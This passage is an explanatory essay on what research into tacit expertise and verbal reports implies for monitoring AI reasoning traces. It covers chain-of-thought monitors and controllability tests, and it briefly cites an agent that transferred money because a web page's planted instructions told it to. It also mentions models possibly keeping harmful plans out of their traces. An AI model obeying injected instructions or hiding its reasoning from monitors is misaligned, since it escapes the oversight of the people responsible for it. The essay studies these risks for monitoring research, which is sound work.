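# What research on tacit expertise and verbal overshadowing implies for reading AI reasoning traces

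## What a reasoning trace is, and three questions to ask of any verbal report

People who are good at something often cannot say how they do it. A fast typist hits the right key several times a second, yet typists do poorly when asked to label a blank keyboard diagram. Psychologists call knowledge tacit when people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, seems at first like the opposite case, because a current model will write a page or more of reasoning, mostly in ordinary sentences, before it answers a hard question. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT).

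The companies that build these models read the traces, or have other models read them, to check whether a model is making a mistake or doing something it should not. This works only if the words are reliably related to the process that produced them. Psychologists have argued about that relation in people for fifty years. They have reported experts who leave out much of what they do when they explain it, and people who sincerely misstate their reasons for a choice. They have also reported that describing something can make people worse at some tasks, such as recognising a face they have described. This effect is called verbal overshadowing. How much of this applies to a language model depends partly on what a trace is, mechanically.

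### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. The program turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recombines the numbers from the layer below. Engineers call these intermediate numbers activations. The network then produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Each run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again, so writing a 500-token paragraph ordinarily takes 500 forward passes.

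Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24 and allows only the number as a reply. The network has to do all the work of reaching 408 before it outputs the number, and that work leaves no text. If the model may write first, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them. The 340 is now part of the input, and later passes through the network can use it just as they use the question.

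Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the trace for this reason as a form of working memory. The details matter a little here. A later forward pass does have access to activations from earlier positions in the text, so the network doesn't start from nothing each time. But information only travels up the stack. A result that the network reaches near the top can get back to the bottom, for further work, only as a written token. (Hence the argument that sufficiently long chains of reasoning have to go through the text.)

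The distinction between written tokens and unwritten activations is sharp enough that researchers have tried to quantify it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind to find the longest path through the computation that never passes through something a person could read. If tokens count as readable and activations do not, the length of that path roughly measures how much step-by-step work a model could do without writing any of it down. The measure depends on the design of the network, and designs are changing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's current models, is reportedly a "looped" transformer, in which activations go through some of the same layers repeatedly before a token comes out. The description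 of a single pass through the layers is too simple for such a model.

### Reasoning models and their monitors

Users first got a chain of thought by telling an ordinary model to think step by step, which helped it do better on hard problems. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length by default. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits OpenAI's o1 with making the idea popular in 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and published its training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Raschka now calls reasoning models a standard part of new releases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family came with five or six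 reasoning effort settings for each model.

In the pure form of this training, the developer rewards only the answer, not the trace, which is much of the reason traces are interesting to read. Korbak and colleagues explain that when an ordinary model is prompted to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. A reasoning model's trace comes under pressure only through its contribution to the final answer, so it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. The difference is something like that between a person's working notes and a letter to their manager. It shrinks if developers also grade the trace for length, style or inoffensiveness, as some forms of training do.

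A monitor is a person or a model that reads another model's trace, its actions or both, looking for misconduct or error. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is typically one frontier model reviewing another. Its *Technical primer* (2026) lists the targets as mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The actions are the model's outputs and its "tool calls", the commands it uses to run code, open web pages or send messages (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). If the monitor flags something, the surrounding software can block the step, substitute a safer one or send the case for closer review.

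A reasoning trace can reveal a reason for an action that a log of actions would not show. In one example collected by Korbak and colleagues, a model acting on someone's behalf visited a web page where an attacker had planted instructions, and its trace contained the words "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log of actions would have shown only a transfer, which is a common request. The trace can also arrive before the action, which leaves time to stop it. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, makes its policy case largely on that ground. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, warns in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressure could close what it calls a fragile window for monitoring traces.

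### Reports during and after the task

Psychologists separate verbal reports by when the person gives them. A concurrent report is what the person produces during the task, as when a chess player mutters through candidate moves with the clock running. A retrospective report comes afterwards and describes how the person did the task, as when an interviewer asks the same player that evening why she gave up the bishop. Her answer depends on memory, and she may work out what she must have been thinking from how the game went.

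By this test a reasoning trace is a concurrent report, since the model writes it before the answer. If a user then asks the model how it reached the answer, the reply is retrospective, and it may have little to do with the trace even when the trace is still in view. A trace written before the answer can still be an after-the-fact justification, because the network may have all but settled on an answer by the second line and use the remaining forty to build a case for it. "Report" is also an odd word for the trace, since nobody asked the model to describe its thinking. The model writes because writing helped it get answers right in training, not to inform a reader.

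### Completeness, accuracy and reactivity

Three things can go wrong with any such report, and they come apart more easily than one might expect.

A report is complete if it contains everything that drove the behaviour. An antiques dealer might turn down a chair and explain that the screws are machine-made, so the chair is later than the seller believes. Her explanation is true, and the screws did affect her decision. But the chair had also felt too light when she lifted it, and she would have refused it for that alone. She doesn't mention the weight because she never registered it as a reason. Her report is accurate but incomplete, and an apprentice who learned the trade from her explanations would buy the next light chair that had hand-cut screws.

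A report is accurate if what it does contain is true of the process. Suppose a company has a model choose between two job applicants. In its trace, the model compares their experience and then their references, and picks the applicant whose file is on top. Someone swaps the files and runs the model again. It now picks the other applicant, after an equally sensible comparison. The order of the files determined the choice, so both traces gave false reasons for it, even if every statement about the applicants was correct. If the model also makes the same picks when it has to answer immediately, with no trace, then writing the trace didn't harm the decision, but the trace still failed to describe how it was made. A reader who saw only one of the two traces would have had no reason to suspect this.

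Researchers who study language models usually call accuracy "faithfulness", and some also use the word to cover omissions. This is unfortunate because the dealer's explanation and the hiring trace call for different remedies. With the dealer, readers should keep believing what she says and look for what she left out.

Reactivity is a change in thinking or performance caused by the demand for a report. Suppose a bookkeeper adds long columns of figures in her head and rarely makes a mistake. An auditor asks her to say every partial sum and carry aloud, and to explain each carry as she makes it. Halfway down, she loses her place and gets the total wrong. Her report is a complete and accurate record of what she did that afternoon, but it is much weaker evidence of how she adds when nobody is asking, because the request changed how she added. Reactivity can also improve performance, since a person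 made to explain each step may slow down and do better.

None of these faults is visible in the report's wording. To test completeness or accuracy, an experimenter has to change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes too, for example by swapping the files or hiding a lead weight in the seat of the chair. To test reactivity, the experimenter has to compare people who report as they work with people who do the same task in silence. The first kind of test is easier with models than with people, because a model can be run on the same question a thousand times with one detail changed, while a person remembers the previous attempt. The comparison with silence is harder with models. A bookkeeper can still do arithmetic when she stops talking, but a reasoning model uses its trace to work out the answer. If its score drops without the trace, that doesn't show whether having to report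 disturbed its reasoning.

How much each fault matters depends on why someone is reading the trace. A monitor looking for a planned theft can still use a very incomplete trace, provided the plan is in it. Korbak and colleagues say that a trace need not represent the whole process to be worth having as one safeguard among several. They also say that if the harmful part of the reasoning can take place in activations, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that the model is harmless.

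### Three measures for models

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the evidence it can see. That evidence may include the model's actions and activations as well as its trace, so a model with an uninformative trace could still be fairly monitorable if its actions made any misbehavior obvious. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) study monitorability using two proxies that are easier to measure, controllability and no-CoT capability, and call both imperfect.

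Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace may contain. A model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to keep a plan out of it. The standard test, which OpenAI introduced in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (the title describes the models of that time), pairs an ordinary exam or coding problem with a rule that applies to the reasoning but not to the answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses rules such as leaving out a given word, numbering every sentence, or reasoning in Spanish. The score measures how fully the model complies. Leaving out a word on request differs from hiding a motive, and OpenAI concedes that the ideal test would use a model that had something to hide.

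A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured in minutes of skilled human work, that it solves half the time without writing any reasoning. It adapts a measure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by the evaluation group METR, which rates a task by how long a human expert needs. Researchers give the model tasks of many lengths, most of which call for a one-token answer, and fit a falling curve to its success rate. In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where h is the horizon and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The fit needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, Astra got nearly everything right on about a quarter of the problem sets and did poorly on some others, such as sudoku, but the collection had too few long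 tasks to show at what length Astra stops succeeding. The estimate of h therefore depends heavily on assumptions about longer tasks that Astra hasn't been given.

### Do findings about people predict anything about traces?

There is a reasonable case that findings about people's verbal reports also apply to reasoning traces. Models learned to write from human text, including a good deal of people explaining themselves, and Korbak and colleagues think this is why models tend to use the trace much as people use language. Also, in both the typist and the model, a lot of the processing is never put into words.

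However, a model's next token depends on every token of the trace before it, whereas the typist's fingers do not depend on anything the typist says. Similar prose is also poor evidence of a similar process, because a system trained on human explanations would produce human-sounding explanations whatever was happening in its layers. Better evidence would have to come from experiments showing that model and human reports fail under the same conditions. The likeness may well be uneven. Models could omit routine steps much as experts do and yet show nothing like verbal overshadowing, or the reverse, which is a reason to ask about completeness, accuracy and reactivity separately.

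## What experts leave out when they explain a skill

A good cook teaching someone to make dough may say to add water until it feels right. Her explanation is incomplete, though she isn't hiding anything. In the 1940s, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the usual terms for such cases when he distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He was arguing against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. A person can consult a rule well or badly. If doing it well required consulting a further rule, the same would apply to that rule, and the person would never get to act. So at least some know-how must work without consulting a rule first. One of Ryle's examples is a witty person who makes good jokes but can't give a recipe for them when asked.

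Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the term tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face in a crowd but can't say which features they went by. Polanyi also worked out a rule cyclists follow to keep their balance. When they start to tip to one side, they steer towards that side, and for a given tilt the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and it would be little help to a child learning to ride.

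How far skill is separate from factual knowledge is still disputed. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* challenges the separation, which most twentieth-century philosophers and psychologists accepted. The obvious counterexample to its claim is H.M., an amnesic patient who got better at drawing in a mirror without remembering that he had practised. The dispute matters little to someone reading a report, though, because a person could rely on a fact and still be unable to state it when asked.

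The reason the knowledge has gone unspoken matters more. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how physicists pass on their techniques, sorted tacit knowledge by this reason in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so. The expert may be guarding a trade secret, may assume that the listener already knows, or may have a habit whose importance nobody has noticed. In the 1970s Collins found that no laboratory had managed to build a new type of laser from published papers alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

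Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how the body and brain work. A cyclist can't find it by introspection, but someone with measuring instruments or some physics may be able to describe it, as Polanyi did. Collective tacit knowledge is the strongest form. To cycle through a particular city's traffic, a person has to know what drivers there consider rude, reckless or normal, and keep up as this changes. Collins thinks people acquire such knowledge only by living among those who have it, and that nobody knows how to write it all down.

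So a step may be missing from an explanation because no one has ever stated it, because the expert has no access to it, or because no statement would capture it. The omission looks the same in each case. Polanyi's slogan doesn't settle which reason applies, though it is often quoted as if it did.

### How practice takes steps out of attention

Psychologists have a standard account of how experts could lose access to their own steps. In 1964, Paul Fitts described three stages of learning a skill, which a later textbook by Fitts and Michael Posner made famous. In the cognitive stage, the learner works from instructions, slowly and with many mistakes. A new driver thinks about the clutch, then the gear lever, then the clutch again. In the associative stage, the learner still relies on the instructions for some parts of the task, while other parts have started to merge. In the autonomous stage,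 performance is fast, errors are rare, and the driver can change gear while holding a conversation.

These stages describe the change but don't explain it. In 1982 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a mechanism and built it into a computer model of the mind. The current model, ACT-R, has two kinds of knowledge, which *ACT* (Anderson, 1996) calls declarative and procedural. Declarative knowledge consists of facts that the system has to retrieve from memory, while procedural knowledge consists of if–then rules that act whenever their conditions hold. In the first version of Anderson's mechanism, practice compiled facts into rules. He later abandoned that version, partly for lack of evidence and partly because it learned faulty rules that could trap the program in endless loops. *Production Compilation* (Taatgen and Lee, 2003) describes the more cautious mechanism that replaced it and applies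 it to people learning a simulated air traffic control game.

A new player of this game has read two relevant facts. To land a plane, one must look at a part of the screen called Hold Level 1, and Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left. The player also has some all-purpose rules for following instructions:

1. If there is a task to do, fetch the next instruction from memory.
2. If the instruction is to look at something, fetch its location from memory.
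3. If a location has come to mind, move the eyes there.

A beginner therefore fetches two facts for every landing, which is slow. When two rules run one after the other, the learning mechanism merges them and writes the fetched fact into the new rule. The first merger produces the rule "if you have to land a plane, fetch the location of Hold Level 1". The second produces "if you have to land a plane, move your eyes to the bottom left", which requires no fetching.

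The theory therefore predicts that people report less as their skill grows. The words "Hold Level 1" come to mind during a beginner's attempt, so the beginner can mention them, but they don't come to mind during an expert's. The expert may still be able to recite the instruction afterwards, because the merger doesn't erase it. But in ACT-R an unused fact gradually loses activation, so a retrospective explanation may eventually omit it too. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) similarly describe how people who learn from worked examples develop general rules with repeated practice and stop going back to the example.

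Taatgen and Lee add that people form these specialised rules only for situations that come up often. Someone might learn to see 1 + 2 + 3 as 6 in a single step, but probably not 9 + 3 + 4. If that is right, we would expect experts to leave out mostly the routine parts of the job. In unusual cases they would still have to stop and recall facts, so they would have something to report.

### Typists

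Typing seems a good test because keys have definite positions, so the experimenter can mark the answers. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, asked people about those positions in several ways. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) describes the simplest version, in which a hundred people took a short typing test and then had 80 seconds to write the letters in their places on a drawing of a blank keyboard. They typed an average of 72 words a minute, about six keystrokes a second, with 94% accuracy, but placed an average of only 15 letters correctly on the drawing.

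The typists knew some of the layout, since they placed 15 of the 26 letters correctly, and filling in a diagram against the clock isn't much like typing. When the experimenters cued one key at a time instead, accuracy rose to 79%, so a good part of the shortfall came from the way they had first asked. Even then, the typists were clearly less accurate than when they typed.

*Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010) suggests that skilled typists can recover some of the missing answers by typing. Typists in the experiment judged the direction from one key to another. Some only imagined the keyboard, some could look at it, and some typed the two letters before answering. Those who only imagined it were slower and made larger errors than the other two groups. Typing the letters helped, presumably because people could notice where their fingers had gone, much as an observer would.

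Self-reports also fit the idea that learners begin with facts and lose them through practice. In *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, people who rated themselves better typists said they paid less attention to their fingers and the keyboard. Another result from Snyder and colleagues doesn't fit so well. They had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard. If the idea were right, these typists should have known the new layout much better than the old one. After two hours with it, they placed 17 letters correctly, about as many as typists manage on the familiar keyboard after twelve years.

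Gordon Logan, who supervised the research, concluded that typists never consciously learn the key positions. The research doesn't settle this, because participants took the test only after they had become reasonably proficient, and a learner might know where a key is for a few minutes and then forget it.

Logan also recalled that typing classes in his youth began with memorising the keyboard, whereas most people now learn it by trial and error. Experts may therefore be unable to describe a step either because they have forgotten the words for it or because they never had any. In the second case, asking them to think back to their training won't help.

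### Ball catchers

Typists mostly leave gaps when they explain their skill. Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes found that people who catch balls instead give a false explanation when asked how a catcher knows whether to run forwards or backwards.

When a ball is on course to hit someone in the eye, the angle of their gaze up at it keeps increasing, more and more slowly, even as the ball falls. The ball will land short if the angle starts to fall, and go overhead if the angle increases faster and faster. Earlier studies had found that people running to catch a ball adjust their speed to keep the angle rising at a decreasing rate. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, tested whether catchers know this.

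Researchers first asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they knew where to run to catch a ball. A physics graduate student, the only one to mention the angle of gaze, tried to derive the answer on the spot and still got the angle's role wrong. Some of the others credited "experience", and the rest said that they watched for the top of the ball's flight and stayed put if the ball peaked halfway to them. They can't be doing this, because fielders set off in the right direction before the ball peaks. A person facing the ball also can't see when it peaks, because the angle of gaze keeps rising smoothly.

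In a second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change on five different flights. Average accuracy reached 98% for one flight but fell to 28% for the ball caught at eye level, the flight that produces the guiding pattern. The students were about equally confident throughout. Reed and colleagues suspect that even the correct answers came from picturing the flight from the side and assuming that the gaze rises and falls with the ball. That assumption gives the right answer for a ball that lands short and the wrong one for a ball that reaches the eye. If so, a report can be correct even when the speaker has no access to the process it describes, and checking only the easy cases would not reveal this.

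In the third experiment, nine people caught balls while attending to their own gaze, then chose which of seven descriptions matched how it had just moved. On the catches nearest eye level, only one person chose correctly. Six chose "up and then remaining constant", which seems nearly right, since the angle of gaze was rising ever more slowly. Two chose a dramatic drop at the last moment, although the video showed that their gaze had still been rising.

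Catchers may use some other cue and know what it is. Reed and colleagues reply that any such cue would have to rise and fall with the angle of gaze, so a person who knew it should have been able to work out the answer. The last experiment doesn't depend on this reply, because participants had to report only what their eyes had just done. But the experiment was small, and most of the participants' errors were mild.

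The catching rule can be stated in a sentence once someone has worked it out, so it is somatic in Collins's sense. McLeod and a colleague had also built a small artificial neural network that learned to intercept balls using the same strategy. The network stored the rule in the strengths of its connections, not as a sentence. A language model also stores what it has learned in connection strengths, but its training data includes many descriptions of how people do things, some of them wrong.

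### Surgeons, and getting the steps back

Surgeons who teach have more reason to explain their skill than typists or catchers do. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons with a reputation as outstanding teachers. Each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to trainees with little experience of it. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible about steps and decisions. Afterwards each surgeon described the procedure again from memory, and then took part in a cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which a researcher goes through the task with an expert and asks about the decisions behind each step.

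The researchers used the interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and another of decision points (the paper gives both 14 and 16 as the number). They then checked the recordings of the teaching against the lists. The surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps, explained how to perform 26% to 50% of them, and covered 25% to 43% of the decisions.

Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to automatisation, and write that experts have "literally lost access" to what they do. But the same surgeons supplied the missing steps when an interviewer asked the right questions, so they can't have lost access to them altogether. Surgeons might also skip some checklist items for ordinary reasons, such as obtaining consent and making sure that the equipment works, which nobody forgets how to do. On the other hand, a step that no surgeon could recall even under questioning would never have reached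 the checklist, so the true omission rate could be higher. The percentages are rough estimates because they come from three surgeons and one interviewer.

A later study at the same university partly addressed the checklist problem. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the throat to open an airway, and the researchers interviewed three additional surgeons to help build the reference list. While teaching, the experts left out on average 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, although the list had only five decisions. They explained how to carry out an action 13% of the time. In the interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting, which still left a third of the list unmentioned. They may do some of those steps differently.

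Writers on medical training have overstated such results. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* states that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of critical decisions, and treats the missing knowledge as predominantly unconscious. The two surgical studies don't establish either claim. There is better evidence that the interviews are useful. The same article cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on them had a large advantage, 0.87 standard deviations. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, caution that earlier comparisons didn't separate the source of the material from the design of the lessons, so better lesson design may explain some of the advantage.

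Computer scientists had run into the same difficulty decades earlier. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying hundreds of if-then rules. One of them, Stanford's MYCIN, recommended treatment for serious infections. The rules had to come from specialists, and getting them took so many rounds of interviews that Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. Programmers learned to run a draft of the program on a real case and show a specialist the result, because people who couldn't list the missing rules could often say why a particular answer was wrong.

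Another approach was to have a program find the rules. Donald Michie's ExpertEase took examples that a specialist had classified and worked out rules that would sort them the same way. But the specialist still chose which features of each example to record. An antiques dealer who had never noticed that a chair's weight affected their judgment would have left weight out of the data, so the program's rules could not have included it.

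### Chick sexing

The favourite example of a skill that experts can't put into words is sorting newly hatched chicks by sex. Egg producers want only the females, and the sexes look almost the same for the first month. Professional sexers open the chick's vent, look for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and sort up to 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports their claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide and just see a male or a female.

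In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tried to find out whether anyone could state the difference between male and female chicks. Biederman had studied a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost twenty years without finding it. They asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the place that mattered in each picture. They then compared the circled shapes and found that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the contrast, he agreed that it could be used to tell the sexes apart.

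They put this on a single sheet, with instructions on where to look and descriptions of males as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and females as pointed or flat. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chicks sorted the 18 pictures and scored 60.5% on average, where guessing would give 50%. Some of them then spent about a minute with the sheet, sorted the pictures again and scored 84%. The 16 who sorted them again without the sheet went from 59% to 54%. Five professional sexers scored 72% on the same pictures.

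Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices, after a minute's reading, could match a professional at a hatchery, where the work also takes a good deal of manual skill. The pictures in the test came from a collection of rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the professionals rose to 84% and the instructed novices to 90%. The professionals also lacked much of what they normally use. With a live chick they can press on the bump and watch how it changes shape, and in at least one photograph a concave bump looked convex.

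The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the totals. Before instruction, the novices' mistakes on the pictures correlated only weakly with the professionals' (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. The novices now tended to misjudge the same pictures as the professionals, as one would expect if the sheet had captured much of what the professionals were responding to. This doesn't show that the professionals apply the rule as written, because there were only eighteen pictures, and a misleading photograph would fool anyone who relied on shape, however they had learned to do so.

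The professionals said they matched each chick to one of many "types", and Biederman and Shiffrar accept that something like this is probably necessary for rare birds that don't show the contrast. The sexers estimated that they needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and another few years to learn the rare types. A short rule could plausibly replace much of the early learning, and an album of pictures could perhaps speed up the rest.

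The sexers could also describe more of their skill than the legend suggests. They knew they were looking at the bump, which they called the bead, and some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram in training, which consisted of sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. Much of this knowledge was relational in Collins's sense. Someone could have written it down, but apparently no one had given it to these trainees, even after some fifty years of professional chick sexing in America. Carlson agreed with the rule when he saw it in a sketch, whereas most of the ball catchers failed to pick out a correct description of what their eyes had just done.

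## Telling unreportable knowledge from a badly asked question

People may answer a question vaguely because they can't put their knowledge into words or because the question was poor. If an interviewer hadn't shown Heimer Carlson the sketch and had only asked him how he sexed chicks, he might have answered vaguely, and the interviewer might have concluded that his knowledge was beyond words. Psychologists who study implicit learning, which is learning without being aware of what one has learned, have spent decades trying to tell these cases apart. They often use made-up tasks, because an experimenter who writes the rules of a task knows what there is to report.

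### Sorting strings of letters

Arthur Reber introduced the term implicit learning in 1967, in an experiment on what psychologists call an artificial grammar. Reber's was a finite-state grammar, which works like a small map. One begins at a fixed place and moves from place to place, adding a letter with each move, until a move leads to the exit. Here is a small example:

| From | Add the letter | Go to |
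|---|---|---|
| Start | M | A |
| Start | V | B |
| A | T | A |
| A | V | C |
| B | X | C |
| C | R | B |
| C | T | Exit |

The string MTTVRXT is valid. M leads to place A, each of the next two Ts returns to A, V leads to C, R to B, X back to C, and the last T to the exit. MTTRVXT has the same letters but is invalid, because no move from A adds an R.

Reber had people memorise valid strings and then sort new strings into those that fitted the rules and those that didn't. According to Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, they sorted 79% of 44 strings correctly, although they couldn't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously, much as most people speak their own language without being able to explain its grammar. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* quotes a later experiment in which people who said they were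 literally guessing still sorted 65% of strings correctly. (Researchers have since given artificial grammars to language models too.)

### Running a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used tasks in which people control a simulated system. The best known is a sugar factory. On each turn the player chooses how many workers to employ, and the computer shows how much sugar they produced. The usual target is 9,000 tons. Nobody tells the player the equation behind the factory, which Fum and Stocco (2003), in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, give in this form:

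P(t) = 2 × W(t) − P(t−1) + e

P(t) is this turn's output in thousands of tons, W(t) is the number of workers in hundreds, P(t−1) is the previous turn's output, and e is −1, 0 or +1 at random. W and P both range from 1 to 12, and the computer replaces any output outside this range with the nearest limit. If the last output was 5,000 tons and the player employs 800 workers, the factory makes 11,000 tons (16 − 5 = 11), give or take 1,000.

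The equation is awkward because it subtracts the last output. Suppose the factory is making 6,000 tons and the player sensibly hires 900 workers and keeps that number. Without the random part, output would jump to 12,000 tons, fall back to 6,000, and keep alternating between the two. The player does better to hire 700 or 800 workers for one turn, which brings output to about 8,000 or 10,000 tons, and only then settle on 900. Experimenters count anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as a hit, to allow for the random part.

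Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. People who received a detailed verbal explanation of how a system worked answered more questions correctly, but they hit the target no more often than people who didn't receive one. Participants who controlled a system well tended to do slightly worse on the questions.

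Broadbent and his colleagues took such results as evidence for two ways of learning, one effortful and reportable, the other passive and hard to report. In 1988 Hayes and Broadbent seemed to confirm this with a related task. They changed the rule partway through and had people generate random letters or digits while adapting to the change. The distraction did more harm in a version of the task that people could describe than in one they couldn't, as expected if only reportable learning needs working memory. But Green and Shanks repeated the experiment and found no such difference.

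### What the question has to ask for

Shanks and St. John argued that experiments like these don't establish unconscious learning unless the questions meet two requirements. The questions must ask for the knowledge that drives performance (the information requirement), and they must be able to bring out all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does (the sensitivity requirement).

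Some experiments from the 1950s illustrate the information requirement. Experimenters asked people to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured approval after every plural noun. People began to produce more plurals but apparently couldn't say what earned the murmur. In 1961 Dulany found that people thought they earned it by staying with the same kind of thing. Someone who got a murmur for "emeralds" would go on to "rubies". This theory was wrong, but following it led people to say more plurals, and they could report it.

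The same mistake can happen with letter strings. Suppose someone has seen MVT, VXT and MTTVRXT from the grammar above and remembers only which letters were next to each other. She correctly rejects MTTRVXT because she has never seen TR or RV. But she wrongly accepts MVXT because MV, VX and XT are all familiar, although this grammar allows X after V only when V is the first letter. If the experimenter asks her for the rules, she can't state any, and the experimenter may conclude that she follows rules she can't report. In fact she was using remembered letter pairs, which she can report if the experimenter asks whether she has seen VX.

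Real participants behave much like her. Shanks and St. John describe an experiment by Servan-Schreiber and Anderson, who trained people on strings with gaps, such as T PPP TX VS. People later accepted half of the invalid strings that put familiar chunks in the wrong order, such as PPPTXTVS, but only 26% of those that broke up the chunks. They might have accepted more of the reordered strings if they had relied on chunks alone, but they accepted only 70% of the valid strings they had already seen, and reordering also created unfamiliar pairs where the chunks met.

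Perruchet and Pacteau got similar results without putting gaps in the strings, and they also tested letter pairs directly. Of 25 pairs that had appeared in training, people rated only three as less familiar than any of the new pairs. A program that sorted strings using only the frequency of pairs did about as well as the participants, except that the participants also noticed how strings began and ended.

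Memory for fragments doesn't explain every result. In an experiment by Altmann and colleagues, people who had studied letter strings were slightly better at judging sequences of tones that followed the same grammar, with about 5% more correct classifications. They can't have done this by recognising letter pairs. Shanks and St. John suggest that people had learned something simple, such as that the first two symbols are never the same, and could have reported it if asked. They may be right, but they are guessing how people would have answered. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* finds credible evidence on both sides of the argument over whether people learn rules or fragments. It also points out that grammars like Reber's make the argument hard to settle, because a list of the allowed chunks captures most of their structure.

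### The sugar factory questionnaire

Berry herself later helped to show that the sugar factory questionnaire poorly matched what players learn. In one question, players had to predict what would happen if the workforce rose from 600 to 900 when output was 6,000 tons. In the game, they have the reverse problem of working out how many workers will bring output to 9,000 tons. A player might know that very well without knowing what happens far from the target.

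Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, noted that there are 144 combinations of last output and new workforce, and that the questions sample from the whole range. Good players spend most of their time near the target, so they see few of these combinations, while bad players stray further from it and see more. Bad players might answer more questions correctly simply because they have seen more of the answers.

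In their first experiment, 38 students each played two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who saw more combinations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students were right on 56% of questions about combinations they had seen and 39% of the others. These results are decent support for the explanation, but a second experiment complicated it. Buchner and colleagues gave some players a new target in each block, which made them explore more of the factory. These players saw about 40 combinations, compared with 31 for players with a fixed target, but answered fewer questions correctly.

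It is still unclear what players learn. Some models store particular cases, such as a number of workers that succeeded after a certain output. Fum and Stocco built a program that instead chooses among simple strategies, such as repeating the last number if it hit the target, or hiring more workers if output was too low. The program learns only to favour the strategies that have succeeded. It explains why people find a target of 3,000 tons easier than 9,000 (10.6 hits against 7.3 in the first phase), because some strategies happen to work better for the lower target. Storing cases does not obviously explain the difference.

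If Fum and Stocco are right, the experimenter should ask players which strategies they used, not what the factory would do next. The information requirement is generally difficult to meet because an experimenter needs a good theory of what people have learned before choosing the question, and that theory is often what the experimenter set out to test.

### Helping people remember without letting them guess

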